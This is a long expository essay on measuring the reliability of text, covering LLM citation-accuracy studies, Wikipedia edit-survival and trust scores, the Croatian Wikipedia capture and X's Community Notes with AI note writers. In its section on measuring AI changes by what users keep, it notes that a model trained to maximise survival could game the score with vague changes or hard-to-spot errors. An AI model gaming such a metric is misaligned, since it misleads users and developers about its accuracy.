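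*OpenBioRQ* (2026) asked three more recent models about unsolved biomedical questions and examined 4,649 citations to real publications. An LLM judge found that 37.4 per cent of them supported the claim, 46.7 per cent supported it partly and 15.9 per cent didn't support it. A second judge found that 10.6 per cent didn't support it. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support elsewhere in a paper. Even so, confirming that a paper exists isn't enough to show that it supports the claim.

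Asking a model for an exact quotation makes its claims easier to check, but doesn't ensure that the quotation supports them. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this with medical claims whose quotations appeared word for word in the source. By a strict standard, the quotations supported 36.2 per cent of GPT-4.1 mini's claims, 62.4 per cent of GPT-5.4 mini's and 79.0 per cent of GPT-5 mini's. By a lenient standard, all three scored above 87 per cent. Longer claims have more room for details the source doesn't contain, and GPT-5.4 mini's strict score was 77.2 per cent for claims of fewer than 25 words but 51.5 per cent for those of 35 words or more.

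### Whether readers should trust Wikipedia

Philosophers have argued about whether these arrangements give readers good reason to believe what they read. Fallis thinks Wikipedia's effects on people's knowledge are good on balance. He considers its reliability, but also how much people can learn from it, how quickly, and how many of them can use it. He also argues that Wikipedia should be compared with the free websites people would otherwise find through a search engine, not with Britannica.

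This is a good argument for having Wikipedia, and the accuracy studies mostly support it. Magnus replies that readers can't use it to decide which claims to believe. Fallis accepts that people should double-check when a lot is at stake, but admits they often don't.

Magnus worries that collective editing removes the clues that help readers spot unreliable writing. Someone who writes about physics like a high school student probably isn't a physicist. But on Wikipedia, a volunteer who knows no physics may tidy the style and leave the mistakes. Other volunteers delete absurd claims, so the false claims that remain tend to be plausible.

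He illustrates this with an imaginary editor who, using common sense, never rejects a true claim and catches 95 per cent of false ones. If 90 out of 100 claims are false, the editor leaves 10 true claims and, on average, 4.5 false ones, so almost a third of the remaining claims are false. If only 10 out of 100 are false, which is more realistic, about one remaining claim in 180 is false. The editing helps in both cases, but a reader with the same common sense can't improve on it, because everything left already seems plausible to her. If she becomes more confident because the article sounds right, she is counting the editor's check twice.

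Fallis replies that spelling and grammar mistakes don't correlate with inaccuracy, so readers lose little when editors fix them. He adds that removing an absurd claim protects people who wouldn't have recognised it as absurd. He is probably right about spelling, but Magnus means subtler cues, such as whether a writer sounds familiar with the subject.

Citations could replace the lost clues, though Magnus points out that contributors can invent or misdescribe sources and that readers seldom look up works that aren't online. Walden and colleagues' results suggest he is right not to trust a footnote merely because it is there. But not every reader has to check the source, because one person who finds a problem can fix the sentence or tag it for everyone else.

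Another dispute is about testimony, the philosophical term for learning something from another person's word. An article with hundreds of editors has no obvious speaker. Ross's *Philosophers analyze Wikipedia* summarises two 2009 papers on the question. Deborah Tollefsen argues that a mature article reflecting the consensus of many editors can count as a group's testimony, while other articles are better understood as the testimony of their main authors. She compares Wikipedia to a child, whose claims need more scrutiny than an adult's.

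Maturity is an imperfect guide, since even a well-established article may contain a sentence that nobody has checked. Citations also make Tollefsen's question less pressing, because a reader who opens the newspaper cited for a sentence can rely on the newspaper's testimony, whatever the article's status. The question matters most for uncited text and for the many readers who never open a source.

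K. Brad Wray is more sceptical and disputes the idea that an "invisible hand" will remove Wikipedia's errors even though nobody is in charge. He argues that the invisible hand works in science because scientists' reputations depend on peer review, whereas Wikipedia's editors face few or no consequences for mistakes. He also blames a culture of practical jokes, which he suggests might fade if contributors had to wait months to see their work appear.

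Such a delay would hold up corrections as well as jokes. Wikipedia already benefits somewhat from the incentives Wray values, because the scientists and journalists it cites have reputations to lose. But this helps only if editors report their sources accurately, and an editor who misreports one risks little. Wray's objection therefore still applies to how editors report their sources, although a misreported source is usually easier to detect than a false claim with no source.

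Sanger wants experts to have a formal role. According to Ross, he argued in 2009 that Wikipedia's better articles depend on editors voluntarily deferring to people who know the subject. He hypothesized that where editors don't defer, an article's quality will fluctuate around the highest level that its "most persistent and aggressive" followers permit. Steinsson later argued that Wikipedia has become more reliable, which counts somewhat against this hypothesis, at least for the encyclopedia as a whole.

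Sanger's alternative was Citizendium, an encyclopedia that gave experts the final say in their fields. *Shirky and Sanger, or the costs of crowdsourcing* notes that Citizendium had trouble recruiting contributors. Experts may well improve the articles they work on, but an encyclopedia also needs enough people to write the rest. Wikipedia can use experts' knowledge without recruiting them, because it cites their publications.

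More recently, Sanger's *Let the public rate articles* proposed that every article display ratings from verified members of the public and from AI models. Wikipedia had a feedback tool from 2010 to 2013. In a 2011 survey, more than 90 per cent of users found it useful, but editors opposed it, partly because they lacked the resources to moderate and answer the comments. Sanger finds that reason unconvincing, given how successful the volunteer project is, and thinks AI could now help.

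Ratings could reveal bias or missing material that an article's regular editors overlook. They are less suited to finding plausible errors, because a reader who can't tell that a date is wrong won't lower the score for it. Sanger expects AI ratings to work less well for accuracy and sourcing than for bias, completeness and style. Unlike a low score, a reader's report that a footnote doesn't support its sentence gives editors a specific claim to check.

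### AI reviewers with something to consult

Suppose five AI reviewers are checking a claim about a drug's maximum dose, and four of them remember the same wrong figure. If they can only read one another's answers, the fifth can argue for the correct figure but will probably be outvoted. If they can also open the drug's official label, the fifth can point to the line that gives the dose. Even if all five started out wrong, they could find the right dose on the label.

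Source material helps a reviewer only if it contains the answer. In Han and colleagues' solar cell study, the strongest judge improved only slightly when it was given the material retrieved by the system it was judging. A reviewer that sees only the evidence the author chose may repeat the author's mistakes, so it should be able to do its own searches.

*RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a prototype that checks citations in scientific manuscripts much as the editor checked the newspaper. It picks out the sentences with citations, confirms the references in scholarly databases and retrieves the papers that are free to read. It then finds the relevant passages and gives a verdict with an explanation, which a human reviewer can check. Like Walden and colleagues' study, it can't assess sources that are inaccessible to it.

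Citogenesis could also happen with AI reviewers. If a model's mistake ends up on a website, another model may find it there and treat it as independent confirmation. A reviewer would need to find out where the website got the claim, as Wikipedia's editors did with the Casio watch.

For some claims, there may be no outside source to consult. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) examines encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from memory, checking 20,092 claims against Wikipedia and selected web pages. As the articles moved further from the starting topics, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94 to 56 per cent. The share shown to be false stayed below 2 per cent, and the rest were unverifiable. Because unverifiable claims may also be false, these figures can't establish *LLMPEDIA*'s conclusion that the model isn't making more false claims about obscure subjects. Wikipedia's rules would exclude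 unverifiable claims. An evaluator should probably record them as unknown, even if every model on a panel agrees with them.

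## Edit survival and article grades as measures of quality

Checking claims against sources is slow because someone has to check each one. Wikipedia's page histories provide evidence of quality that is quicker to collect. Whenever an editor saves a new version of an article, the history records which parts of earlier editors' work she kept and which she removed. Researchers have used these choices to score edits, editors and articles without asking anyone to rate anything.

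### Scoring an edit by what later editors keep

Adler and de Alfaro (2007), in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, compared three versions of an article: the one before an edit, the one just after it, and a later one by someone else. Their formula is

edit quality = [d(before, later) − d(after, later)] / d(before, after).

Here d is the distance between two versions, roughly the number of words added, deleted or moved to turn one into the other. The numerator measures how much closer the edit brought the article to its later version. Dividing by the size of the edit gives a score from −1, if later editors completely undid it, to +1, if they kept all of it.

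Suppose an editor adds 20 words, and 15 of them remain in a later version that is otherwise unchanged. The later version differs from the original by 15 words and from the edited text by 5, so the score is (15 − 5)/20 = 0.5. The table shows other outcomes for the same 20 words.

| What later editors do | d(before, later) | d(after, later) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 20 words | 20 | 0 | +1 |
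| Delete 5 words | 15 | 5 | +0.5 |
| Replace all 20 with 20 different words | 20 | 10 | +0.5 |
| Delete 10 words | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Delete all 20 words | 0 | 20 | −1 |

The complete rewrite scores 0.5 because Adler and de Alfaro count a replaced word as half a word of distance. If they had counted it as one deletion plus one insertion, the rewrite would have scored −1, the same as a revert. They chose the smaller distance to give some credit to authors whose text others later improve. But the score is the same whether the second editor polished the wording or replaced a false claim with a true one.

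A graded score also captures much more than a count of reverts. *TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) traced every word in the English Wikipedia's articles up to October 2016. About 15 per cent of revisions completely undid another revision, while 51 per cent partly undid one. Many of the partial cases were probably small corrections.

### From edits to reputations

Adler and de Alfaro used these scores to calculate each author's reputation. Their program updates the reputations of an article's recent authors whenever someone revises it, based on how much of their work the new version keeps. Revisions by editors with high reputations count for more. An author who adds 20 words loses reputation only if six or fewer of them remain, but the program then multiplies the penalty by about 19.

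New authors start with a reputation near zero, no higher than a known vandal's. If they started any higher, vandals could restore their standing by opening a new account. Anonymous authors stay at the starting value permanently.

On sites such as eBay, where users rate each other, people can damage a rival's reputation by leaving a bad rating. To do the same under Adler and de Alfaro's system, an editor would have to undo the rival's work, and would lose reputation herself if others restored it.

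They tested the system by checking whether an author's reputation at the time of an edit predicted what happened to the edit afterwards. They called an edit short-lived if its average score over the next few versions was −0.8 or lower. Among registered authors on the French Wikipedia, 5.7 per cent of edits, weighted by the number of words changed, were short-lived. For authors in the bottom fifth of the reputation scale, the figure was 23.9 per cent. Authors with better reputations still made about two-thirds of the short-lived edits.

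When Adler and de Alfaro included anonymous authors, low-reputation authors accounted for 82.9 per cent of short-lived edits. Much of this result presumably comes from knowing which authors are anonymous, which doesn't require a reputation system. Counting registered authors' past edits worked almost as well as the full reputation calculation. By that method, 21.6 per cent of edits by authors with low counts were short-lived. Adler and de Alfaro object that if Wikipedia rewarded edit counts, people would make huge numbers of pointless edits.

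Seven volunteers also rated 680 revisions from the Italian Wikipedia as good, neutral or bad. They rated 66 per cent of short-lived edits by low-reputation authors as bad, compared with only 16 per cent of short-lived edits by other authors. They rated 68 per cent of the latter as good. Editors often undo good work for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as when the news changes or they move a passage to another article. The sample was small and the volunteers often disagreed, but the results suggest that a revert is much weaker evidence against an established author's edit than against a newcomer's.

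### Colouring text by trust

WikiTrust, a program that Adler, Chatterjee and colleagues (2008) describe in *Assigning Trust to Wikipedia Content*, used these reputations to give every word a trust value from 0 to 9. It showed readers the value through the word's background colour, which ranged from dark orange for no trust to white for full trust. When someone changed the Danish prime minister's surname from Fogh to "Fjogh", after a Danish word for a fool, the new spelling appeared on an orange background.

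A new word's trust depends on its author's reputation, but even the most reputable author's words start at about 5.5. Other editors then raise a word's trust by leaving the word in place. If a word has a trust of 4 and an editor with a reputation of 9 revises the article without touching it, its trust rises by a fifth of the difference, to 5. An editor with a reputation of 3 wouldn't raise it at all. In a version designed to resist manipulation, an editor who has raised a word's trust can't do so again until three others have.

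Adler and colleagues tested the program on 1,000 English articles with at least 200 revisions each. Words in the lower half of the trust scale made up 3.4 per cent of the text but 66 per cent of what editors deleted in the next version. These words had a 33 per cent chance of deletion in the next version, compared with 1.9 per cent for all text. The expected lifespan of words with the highest trust was 4.5 times that of words with none.

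This is good evidence that WikiTrust can predict which words editors will delete, but not that trusted words are more likely to be true, because the researchers used stability as a substitute for truth. They considered truth "a poorly-defined notion" and thought having people assess it would take too much work.

The scores also depend on identifying who wrote each word, which is difficult when editors move, delete and restore passages. Flöck and colleagues cite a small test in which WikiTrust identified the right author for only about half the words. Their method was 95 per cent accurate.

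### Predicting survival from who edits what

Some articles are much harder to change than others. Yardım, Kristof and colleagues (2018), in *Can Who-Edits-What Predict Edit Survival?*, built a model that treats each edit as a contest between an editor and an article. In its basic form, the probability that the edit survives is

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(s − d + b)]).

The editor's skill is s, d is now the article's difficulty rather than a distance, and b adjusts for how often edits survive in general. The model estimates all three from past edits. If b is zero, an editor whose skill equals the article's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of success. The chance rises to 88 per cent if her skill is two points higher and falls to 12 per cent if it is two points lower. A fuller version adds a term for how well the editor suits the article, since an editor who succeeds with articles on tennis may fail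 with those on ancient mathematics.

Yardım and colleagues fitted the model to the first 90 per cent of edits in the French and Turkish Wikipedias, then tested how well it identified bad edits, meaning those that later editors mostly undid, among the rest. They compared it with a model from ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, which Wikimedia Foundation researchers developed. The ORES model predicts reverts from more than 80 features of the editor, article and edit, such as the number of vulgar words added. Scores in the table are higher for methods that find more bad edits with fewer false alarms, up to a maximum of 1.

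| Information used | French | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Overall share of bad edits only | 0.131 | 0.168 |
| Editor | 0.313 | 0.410 |
| Editor and article, basic model | 0.399 | 0.494 |
| Editor and article, fuller model | 0.413 | 0.503 |
| ORES features | 0.453 | 0.552 |

Knowing which article someone is editing improves the model's predictions a great deal, and its performance comes fairly close to that of ORES without using the edit's text. It does worse with newcomers, because it has to use averages for editors who weren't in its training data. These editors made about 20 per cent of the test edits.

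The researchers also applied their model to 619,419 proposed changes to Linux, whose maintainers explicitly decide what to include. The fuller model scored 0.527 on this data, slightly higher than the 0.505 scored by a specialised model that used details of the changes and the developers.

The difficulty estimates mostly make sense. An earlier study had listed the ten most controversial articles on the French Wikipedia, including those on Jesus and the politician Ségolène Royal. All ten were among the hardest 3 per cent to edit. An accurate change to one of these pages may be less likely to survive than a careless change to an uncontroversial one. Flöck and colleagues found a similar pattern in the English edition, where new text was less likely to last 48 hours in the 1,000 most-revised articles than in articles generally.

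### Article grades and the models trained on them

Wikipedia's editors also judge whole articles directly. The main grades, from lowest to highest, are Stub, Start, C, B, Good article, A and Featured article. A stub is usually a few sentences long, while a featured article should be comprehensive, well written and thoroughly sourced.

Any editor can assign the lower grades, and members of WikiProjects, which are volunteer groups interested in a particular subject, assign many of them. For Good article status, an editor who hasn't contributed significantly to the article reviews it against a list of criteria. For Featured article status, several reviewers discuss the article publicly, and a coordinator decides whether they have reached consensus. These reviewers may check some of the sources, but no grade guarantees that someone has checked every claim.

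In *Assessing the Quality of Wikipedia Pages Using Edit Longevity and Contributor Centrality*, Qin and Cunningham (2012) tested whether edit survival matches these grades. They scored 9,290 history articles, three-quarters of them Stubs or Starts, by adding up the surviving work of each article's main contributors. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the scores reached 0.78. The scores separated Featured articles from Stubs almost perfectly (0.995), but were less accurate at separating Featured from C-class articles (0.808).

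Some of this agreement follows from how the measures are defined. Stability is one of the criteria for Good and Featured articles, so an article in the middle of an edit war shouldn't qualify. Adding up surviving work also favours long articles with many revisions. Qin and Cunningham found that some short, concise articles with few authors scored near the bottom despite respectable grades.

Some high scores had little to do with good writing. A single edit earned one editor about 92 per cent of the credit for the article on the Battle of Stirling Bridge. The edit reverted a malicious rewrite of the whole page, which was useful but didn't make the editor the article's main author. Other mismatches may have occurred because the grades were wrong. The article on the history of Scotland scored highly while it was graded Start, and editors later raised it to B.

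ORES included models for single edits and models that estimated an article's grade. The grading models learned from articles that editors had already graded, using features such as length and the number of references, headings and images. Neef (2017) notes in *Implementation and Evaluation of a Framework to Calculate Impact Measures* that ORES needed community members to classify examples by hand to give accurate results. The Wikimedia Foundation has since replaced ORES with Lift Wing, a system for running such models, including ones that learn from past reverts.

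A model of this kind learns what the community rewards. If graders overrate long articles with many footnotes, the model will too, and it will count invented references the same as real ones. If editors are quick to revert newcomers, a model trained on reverts will rate newcomers' edits as more likely to be bad. Patrollers may then check those edits more closely and revert more of them, which would make the next model's training data more biased still. Comparing the model's output with past decisions can't reveal this bias, because those decisions are biased in the same way.

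### Where survival departs from truth

Text on a neglected page can survive unchecked, as the longest-lived hoaxes did. Adler and colleagues rejected the time a word has survived as a measure of trust because text on rarely edited pages would become trusted with almost no review. Counting the revisions a word has survived is better, though an editor who fixes a comma may not have read the rest of the page.

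Unnoticed mistakes on busy pages pose a similar problem. Suppose a highly reputable author gives the wrong opening year for a bridge, and five equally reputable editors later work on other paragraphs. Under WikiTrust's basic rules, the year's trust score would rise from 5.5 to about 7.9. In the test articles, 90 per cent of the text scored above 7.6, so the wrong year would look about as reliable as most of the page.

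Text may also last because someone defends it. Wikipedia's policies say that nobody owns an article, but a persistent editor can revert every change she dislikes until the others give up. Her text then scores close to +1 and theirs close to −1, whoever is right. Adler and de Alfaro designed their reputation rules so that reputable authors risk little when they fight low-reputation ones, because they didn't want people to be afraid to revert vandals. This may make the problem worse, since the rules also protect an established editor who reverts a newcomer's correct edits.

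Finally, authors can write text that nobody has much reason to remove. "The bridge opened in the 1930s" is safer than "The bridge opened in May 1934", although it tells readers less. An author who wanted a high score could also avoid controversial pages, or use several accounts to preserve her own work. Adler and de Alfaro thought their system would encourage constructive editing, but they tested it on people who didn't know about the score and so had no reason to manipulate it.

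### Measuring AI changes by what users keep

The same method could work for AI-written text if the software saved each version. When an LLM revises a report, the software would need the text before the change, the text after it, and the version the user eventually sends out. If the model adds 20 words and the user keeps 15, the change scores 0.5. A company could collect millions of such scores without an answer key, and software projects already keep the records needed to do this for AI-written code.

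The main difficulty is that careless users produce high survival rates. Suppose a model makes 100 changes, 20 of which are wrong. Users who check every change and remove only the wrong ones will keep 80. Users who check a random 30 and accept the rest unread will remove about 6 and keep about 94, of which about 14 are wrong. The survival rate is higher in the second case, even though the finished reports are worse.

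A fair measure should therefore count a change as surviving only if there is some sign that a person examined it, for example by opening the source or answering a question about the claim. Other AI models could do some of this checking, but a model that leaves a sentence unchanged may be making the same mistake as the model that wrote it.

The measure also has to account for how difficult the work is, as Yardım and colleagues' model does. In this invented example, model B has a higher survival rate than model A on both routine and disputed text, but a lower rate overall because it gets more of the disputed text.

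| | Routine text: changes kept | Disputed text: changes kept | All changes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 82% |
| Model B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67% |

The simplest remedy is to assign tasks to models at random. Hiding which model made a change would also help, so that users don't accept text merely because they trust the model.

The software should record why users remove or rewrite something. A user may cut an accurate paragraph because the report is too long, just as Wikipedia's editors remove good text when the news changes. A rewrite may improve the style or correct a serious error, and the formula can't distinguish between the two. To find out which it was, someone would have to compare the claims in the two versions, or at least ask the user.

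Developers should be careful about training models to maximise survival. A model could raise its score by becoming more accurate, but also by making vague changes or errors that users are unlikely to spot. The score is probably more informative when developers use it only to monitor a model.

Even then, any such system needs an outside check, which should cover removed changes as well as kept ones. The check can be small, since Adler and de Alfaro's used only seven volunteers and 680 revisions.

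## Agreement between people who usually disagree

Whether an edit survives depends on who can edit the article. If everyone who works on it shares a mistaken belief, the false text stays and its authors earn high scores. Agreement between people who usually oppose each other is better evidence, because a bias that only one side holds can't explain it. On Wikipedia, such agreement can arise when opponents have to work on the same article. The social media platform X uses a formula to look for it.

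### Politically mixed groups of editors

*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) tested whether Wikipedia articles are better when their editors have opposing politics. (This is a different team from the Shi and colleagues who studied retracted papers.) The study used the full edit history of English Wikipedia up to December 2016 and examined about 233,000 articles on politics, social issues and science.

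Wikipedia doesn't record its editors' politics, so the researchers estimated them from what each person had edited. Editors who added text mainly to articles about American conservatism scored close to +1, those who added mainly to articles about American liberalism scored close to −1, and those who had written little on either subject stayed near 0. The researchers measured an article's polarisation as the variance of its editors' scores, which is 0 if they all have the same score and 1 if half are at each extreme.

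The researchers measured quality with one of Wikimedia's grading models, which predicts the right grade 62.9 per cent of the time and is within one grade 90.7 per cent of the time.

More polarised groups of editors wrote better articles in all three subjects. After allowing for the article's length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience, a one-unit increase in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 18.6 for politics, 2.1 for social issues and 1.9 for science. Articles whose editors, on average, leaned to one side had lower grades.

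The figure for politics sounds more dramatic than it is, because one unit is the entire possible range and the variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the regression did not rescale the variance, an increase of 0.04 would raise the odds of a higher grade by about 12 per cent for politics and 3 per cent for the other two subjects.

Talk pages suggest how opponents might improve an article. The most polarised third of groups discussed a slightly narrower range of topics than the least polarised third, but used more varied language. Polarised groups also argued at greater length, made fewer abusive comments, and cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially those on neutrality and original research. This makes sense, because an editor who can't rely on shared assumptions to persuade an opponent has to appeal to sources and rules. One editor described an intense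 conflict over a page related to homosexuality but admitted that "the article is in a better state". Disputes were more bitter when a lone editor faced a like-minded group, and these disputes often ended in a ban.

None of this proves that mixing editors makes articles better. Editors choose what to work on, so a good article on a prominent subject may attract people from both sides. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that mixed groups might do no better than others if their members were assigned at random.

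The measure of editors' politics is rough. The researchers asked 500 editors about their party and received 118 replies, but they could compare the scores with party identification for only 28 Americans, among whom the correlation was 0.35. A liberal who spends her time disputing articles about conservatism would get a conservative score. And because the grading model doesn't check facts, the study can't show that polarised groups write more accurate articles.

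### The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia

From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition of Wikipedia and filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. For example, Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime ran a concentration camp at Jasenovac during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish editions accurately called it a concentration and extermination camp. The Croatian article also gave historians' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as the much lower figures from people who deny the camp's crimes.

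This is an example of capture, in which a like-minded group controls a community's rules and offices and shuts out correction. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) examines why it happened to the Croatian edition but not the Serbian one. The two languages are closely related, both editions started in February 2003, and each has readers on about four million devices a month. Nationalists would have had similar reasons to want control of either. The researchers interviewed 15 people, including editors and administrators from both editions and volunteers who work across many editions.

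One difference was how people gained power. A founder of the Serbian edition said that in its early days anyone who stayed and edited for a month became an administrator, and after two months could appoint others. This produced a politically mixed group, which one editor described as split about 50-50 between liberals and right-wingers.

The founders of the Croatian edition became less active between 2005 and 2007. One of their successors was for a time "practically the only active bureaucrat", a role with the power to appoint administrators. Another leading member coordinated with allies on private channels and gave friends important positions. Two of these friends gained access to the technical data that Wikipedia uses to detect people with several accounts. According to one interviewee, one of the two later fabricated some of this data.

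The Serbian edition also had written procedures for removing administrators. Only accounts that were at least three months old and had made enough recent edits could vote on administrators, which made it harder to rig an election with fake accounts like those the Croatian group often used. As late as June 2021, the Croatian edition's page on administrators had no procedure for removing one, and the edition had no documented policy on when administrators could block someone. An interviewee recalled an administrator blocking an editor who had pointed out the far-right bias, supposedly for breaking a rule against hate speech.

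In addition, Serbia had an active local Wikimedia organisation. It didn't control the articles, but its public work made a takeover harder to hide.

On the captured edition, false text could survive for years because administrators blocked the people who would have changed it. The remaining editors' acceptance of the text was therefore weak evidence that it was accurate. Volunteers eventually got many of the administrators removed, and the Wikimedia Foundation called the episode "project capture" in a 2021 report. The enforcer for AI reviewers suggested in the first section would carry a similar risk unless somebody outside the system could remove it.

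The comparison rests on two editions and on people's memories of events years earlier. The Serbian edition also had more active editors, 318 a month compared with 181, which may have helped protect it, and it had some nationalist bias too. But the explanation is plausible, and Kharazian and colleagues report that editors have complained of similar problems on other editions, including the Azerbaijani one.

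### A formula for agreement across groups

Serbian Wikipedia's group was mixed partly by luck. Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, directly measures agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes with links to sources, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note under the post only if enough people from opposing sides find it helpful. This way of ranking contributions is called bridging.

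The system began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. At first, a note needed 84 per cent of its raters to call it helpful, and a large group with the same politics could achieve this alone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the formula that replaced this rule:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

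A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. A program finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings. It gives two people similar values for viewpoint if they have tended to rate notes the same way. Raters don't report their politics, but the resulting scale mostly matches the divide between left and right.

The formula multiplies a rater's viewpoint by a note's viewpoint, so it predicts a favourable rating when the two have the same sign. A favourable rating already predicted from viewpoint does little to raise the note's helpfulness value. X shows the note if that value is at least 0.40.

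Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, every rater has a leniency of 0, and viewpoints are −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right. Eight people on the left call note A helpful, and two on the right call it not helpful. On each side, two people call note B helpful and three call it somewhat helpful.

| | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Average of all ten | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
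|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1.0 for raters on the left and 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for raters on the right, which matches their ratings. Note A has the higher average, but note B has the higher helpfulness value and is the only one above 0.40. If two more people on the left praised note A, its average would rise but its helpfulness value would stay at 0.3.

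If only the eight people on the left had rated note A, their ratings couldn't show whether the note was good or just appealed to the left. The program deals with this by penalising large helpfulness values five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. For ratings 0.8 above the mean, the split with the smallest penalty is a helpfulness of about 0.13 and a viewpoint of about −0.67, so the program attributes most of the one-sided praise to the note's politics.

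Wojcik and colleagues compared this formula with the 84 per cent rule in a survey of Twitter users in December 2021. Republicans rated the notes that the formula selected about ten percentage points more helpful than those from the simpler methods, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

### What has changed since 2022

X has kept the basic formula and the 0.40 threshold but added other requirements. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note's viewpoint value must now be between −0.5 and 0.5, so strongly partisan notes fail even if their helpfulness is high. A note's status can change for two weeks after someone writes it and then becomes permanent. Since late 2025, a second scoring model can also publish notes with fewer ratings, after the original model has scored them.

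Meta has copied the idea on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and has ended its third-party fact-checking in the United States. TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar features. The biggest change on X is that AI systems now write many of the notes.

### AI writers and human raters

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting both people and AI systems write notes while only people rate them. It argued that readers trust Community Notes because of who rates the notes, not who writes them. X accepted its first AI note writer in September 2025.

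Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest AI writer of Community Notes, the Community Writer, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work for SpaceXAI, which runs both the writer and Community Notes. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of the notes that X showed, while using only 22 per cent of volunteers' ratings.

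The Community Writer works largely by predicting what raters will approve. One model picks out posts likely to end up with a helpful note. Two versions of Grok, the company's language model, then search the web and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After submitting a note, the software checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if they look bad, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers from rating notes that would probably fail. When someone rated one of the Community Writer's notes, there was a 29 per cent chance that X would show it, compared with 17 per cent for notes by the top human writers.

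People still write notes on posts that the AI systems miss. Of the posts with a published note, 30 per cent had no AI-written proposals, while 42 per cent had only AI-written ones. The total number of notes shown each day, including those by people and by AI, rose by 86 per cent in the year after AI writers joined.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using more than 108,000 ratings. On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher. The advantage was about ten percentage points among centrists and smallest among raters on the right.

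X nevertheless showed only 13 per cent of these AI notes, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. AI writers could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and got fewer ratings (a median of 22 compared with 51). When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, with an average helpfulness of 0.21 compared with 0.18. When the same person had rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, the two tied in 71 per cent of comparisons.

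Since February 2026, people and AI have also been able to write notes together. Grok writes a draft, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok selects which suggestions to use in the next version. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Grok adopted 37.7 per cent of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2 per cent of those that expressed a value judgement. Final versions scored significantly higher than first drafts, and notes with more revisions tended to improve more.

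Even so, very few of the collaborative notes reached readers.

| Who wrote the note | Share that X showed | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.0% | 23 |
| AI | 14.1% | 12 |
| AI, revised with human suggestions | 1.8% | 5 |

Feedback improves a draft, but each revision counts as a new note and starts with no ratings to show that it is good. Only about 41 per cent of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues recommend carrying some of the earlier ratings forward. Collaborative notes may also deal with harder or less popular posts, since 76.5 per cent of the posts they covered had no other proposed note.

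### Notes that never get enough ratings

Most notes on X never get a verdict. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that of the 1.85 million notes written up to January 2025, 88.1 per cent were marked "needs more ratings", 7.9 per cent were rated helpful and 4.0 per cent were rated not helpful. Laprevotte reports that published notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, by which time most misleading posts have passed their peak audience.

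The formula contributes to this problem because its penalty pulls every note's helpfulness towards zero until there are enough ratings to overcome it. Laprevotte calculates that this has about the same effect as adding nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note:

helpfulness after the penalty = helpfulness before the penalty × ratings / (ratings + 9).

Note B had a helpfulness of 0.5 before the penalty. With ten ratings, its score is 0.5 × 10/19, or about 0.26, so X wouldn't show it yet. It would need 36 ratings of the same quality to reach 0.40. The penalty guards against a few favourable ratings that could be luck or the work of friends, but it also means that passing the threshold depends on how many ratings a note gets as well as on its quality.

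Laprevotte examined about 530,000 waiting notes that met the formula's other requirements and found that 33.7 per cent had good enough ratings but too few of them. Waiting longer often doesn't help, since 44.3 per cent of the older notes in this group received no further ratings after the first day from people whose ratings count towards the score.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. They set the helpfulness of each note in advance, so they could check the algorithm's decisions. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm left only 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes unpublished. When they made the ratings as sparse and uneven as on X, it left more than 40 per cent of them unpublished in every condition they tried, even though all the raters were honest. The notes also varied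 more in quality in the second case, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable, but the shortage of ratings probably explains much of the difference.

AI writers can ease or worsen the shortage of ratings. The Community Writer uses fewer ratings for each note that succeeds, but Li and colleagues warned that large numbers of AI notes could overwhelm the volunteers. X bases each AI writer's daily limit on its recent success. A writer with a net success rate of 10 per cent (notes rated helpful minus those rated not helpful) may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent may submit 500.

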